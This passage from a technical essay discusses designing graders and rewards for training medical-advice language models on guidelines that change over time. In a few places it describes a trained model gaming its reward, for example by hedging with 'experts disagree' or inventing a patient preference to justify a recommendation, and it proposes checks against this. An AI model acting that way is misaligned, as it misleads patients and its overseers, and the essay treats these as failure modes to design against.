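For the woman, the old limits err in the opposite direction, so making the policy more cautious in general wouldn't fix the problem. (The old label also mentioned abnormal creatinine clearance. A careful doctor might have caught her case that way, but a grader that stored only the two creatinine limits would not.)

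Replacing the drug label in the grader's database may not be enough. Textbooks and papers from before 2016 still contain the creatinine limits, so a claim checker that retrieves one of these sources would mark the old rule "supported".

### Language models and superseded guidance

A judge model that relies on what it learned in training may also apply outdated guidelines. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions that included both the current guideline's answer and the answer from an older version. GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. Models did gradually worse on newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at their training cutoff. The researchers suggest that older guidance appears more often in the training text.

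Supplying the new text helps, but models don't always apply all of it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation and the updated evidence for each of 1,709 revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases. Its advice was clinically correct in 91.6% but fully reflected the revision in only 77.9%. Incomplete advice wasn't always clinically wrong. Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong.

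Qwen3-4B was most likely to keep outdated content when the revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7% of cases, compared with 3.0% when the revision added something new). Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced the overall rate of outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but Zeng and colleagues found no clear improvement in how often it applied the full revision.

Models also tend to follow whichever edition they receive. In tests by Bergamaschi and colleagues, providing the current edition raised average adherence to revised guidance by 15.0 points, from 70.9%. Providing the superseded edition made every model do worse than it had with no guideline. A judge model would probably also follow whichever edition it received, so developers should give it only the current text.

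### An answer key that penalizes progress

Huang and colleagues show that an answer key can go out of date. Experts compared MedGUIDE's questions, which use guidelines from 2024, with the latest versions of those guidelines. They found that 92.2% of the answers still matched for the most common liver cancer, but only 43.8% did for the most common lung cancer.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on current guidance in several question formats. The results for lung cancer with their best format were:

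| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer staging, current answers | 44.8% | 58.4% |
| MedGUIDE, mostly outdated answers | 32.7% | 23.2% |

With every format, the updated model scored higher on the current test and lower on the old one, though the sizes of the changes aren't comparable because the two tests use different kinds of question. If MedGUIDE's lung cancer answers supplied the reward, training would push the policy back towards the old guidance.

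High scores on the old test are also suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the lung cancer questions and GPT-5.4 scored 82.1%, but a model that always followed the current guideline could match the old answer key on only about 44% of them. Both models must therefore have given outdated answers to over a third of the questions, although some questions may not have included the currently recommended answer as an option.

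Bhatt and Zitnik trained GUIDER mainly on MedGUIDE, so some of its rewards probably reinforced advice that no longer holds.

### Recording a date and a place for each rule

The most direct remedy for outdated and foreign guidance is to store each rule with its source, country, and the dates it took effect and lapsed. The grader then selects the version that applies to the patient in the prompt. The system should keep old versions, because judging whether a doctor treated someone properly in 2015 requires the rule in force then.

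When a guideline changes, the developer also has to find the training prompts affected. This is easier if the rules are written as code, because a program can run the old and new versions on every stored patient and relabel those whose answers differ. Many revisions won't change the answer. For example, the liver cancer guideline redefined who counts as high-risk, but its advice for a patient with a clear scan and a normal blood test stayed the same. The patients whose answers do change make good training prompts, because a policy can't get them right by repeating the old rule.

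Updating the grader doesn't update a policy that developers have already trained. If many topics change within nine months, a policy that memorizes rewarded answers will soon be out of date. Developers could instead train it to look up a dated source and apply it. But in Bergamaschi and colleagues' tests, open web search raised models' scores on revised guidance by only 4.6 points, less than a third of the gain from giving them the current edition.

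### Accepting several answers

When guidelines leave room for choice, the reference can include several acceptable answers. Bergamaschi and colleagues' grading scale, for example, gives the top score both to answers that match the recommendation and to suitable alternatives, such as an equivalent drug from the same class. GUIDER similarly compares the policy's reasoning steps with several possible paths.

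The set of accepted answers has to depend on the patient. If a grader accepted every drug that any guideline recommends for knee pain, it would pass ibuprofen for the 71-year-old. A very broad set also provides little training signal, because when all the answers earn a reward of 1, each has an advantage of 0. That is appropriate when the choices are equally good, but if one is better, as may be the case with crizotinib and its newer alternatives, the grader needs to rank them.

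### Giving weak recommendations less weight

A developer might multiply the reward by 0.3 when a recommendation rests on weak evidence. With GRPO, this can have no effect at all, because the rescaling cancels any weight that applies to every answer in a group:

| Weight | Rewards of four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

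The weight matters when the weak recommendation is only one part of a larger reward. Otherwise, the developer has to apply the weight after the rescaling, as FaithMed does with its judge's score.

Weighting by evidence alone would also discount most cardiology advice, given Fanaroff and colleagues' figures, even though some of it is obviously right without a trial. The strength of the recommendation may be a better guide, since guideline panels also consider harms and preferences. In the German guideline *S3 Guideline for the treatment of psoriasis vulgaris, adapted from EuroGuiDerm*, "we recommend" means that all or almost all informed people would choose the treatment, while "we suggest" means that most would but a substantial number would not. A low weight suits "we suggest" recommendations because a patient who chooses differently may be making a good decision.

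### Abstaining and asking a panel

The psoriasis guideline also has a category for "We cannot make a recommendation for or against" a treatment. In these cases, a grader has no basis for preferring either choice, so it could leave the choice unscored and still check the rest of the answer for dangers. It could also reward the policy for saying that the guideline leaves the question open, but only when the reference records it as open. Otherwise, the policy could learn to say "experts disagree" as another easy way to hedge.

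Abstaining too often would leave large gaps in training. When Ashrafi and colleagues removed the evidence for five tumour types from their rule-based program, it still caught every error they had planted in the affected cases. But its accuracy fell to 47.9%, because it labelled many well-supported treatments "insufficient information".

A panel of clinicians can fill some of these gaps by deciding once what "frail" means in a rule, or which of two guidelines takes priority for a patient with both diseases. The grader would then apply that decision to every answer. If the panel remains divided, the reference should record both positions as acceptable instead of forcing a majority view. The two oncologists who disagreed about crizotinib were answering slightly different questions, one about approval and the other about the best treatment.

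### When a departure deserves full reward

Good doctors sometimes depart from a guideline on purpose, and it is hard to tell from a written plan whether they did so or forgot something. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 cases. Only 50.5% of the plans fully followed the reference, but 2.0% contained a major error. The researchers note that doctors often spread tests over several visits and leave out those unlikely to help, while a language model can easily list everything.

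Many of the gaps were probably oversights, though. After the physicians saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their plans, 70.0% followed the reference. If they had left those items out deliberately, they would have had little reason to add them. But they may also have deferred to the AI, and no control group revised its plans without seeing the recommendation.

Existing labels often don't record why treatment departed from a guideline. The annotators for *CancerGUIDE* (2025) marked treatment as noncompliant if it differed from the guideline's path, and could also note that the guideline didn't apply. A grader trained only on the compliance label would penalize careful and careless departures equally.

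A justified departure from a guideline is easiest to recognize when another reference supports it. Suppose a guideline recommends a weekly alendronate tablet for the 79-year-old woman's osteoporosis, but she can't sit or stand upright for 30 minutes. The label contraindicates the drug for her because the tablet can injure the oesophagus. An answer that suggests a different treatment for this reason should earn full reward. The grader can check that her profile includes this limitation, that the label supports the reason, and that the alternative is safe for her.

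It can also test whether the reason really influenced the policy, by giving it the same case without that fact:

| Advice when she can't stay upright | Advice when she can | Reward for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Another treatment | The tablet | 1 |
| The tablet | The tablet | 0 |
| Another treatment | Another treatment | 0 |

The last row is too strict if the reference lists several acceptable treatments for a woman who can stay upright. The test works best for strong recommendations with one preferred action.

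Departures that depend on a patient's preferences are harder to grade. If the woman says she doesn't want a thirteenth drug, no reference can show whether she is right. The grader can check that she said so, since a policy could otherwise invent a preference to justify whatever it recommends. It can also check that the answer explains what she would give up and that leaving the treatment out isn't immediately dangerous. Passing these checks should be enough for full reward if the recommendation is weak, but if it is strong, the answer should also suggest discussing the decision with her doctor.

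Some good reasons for departing from a guideline won't appear in any reference. If an answer departs from the guideline, cites a real fact about the patient and passes the safety checks, the grader should withhold its score and send the case to the panel. A score of 0 would train the policy to follow the guideline every time instead of considering the individual patient.
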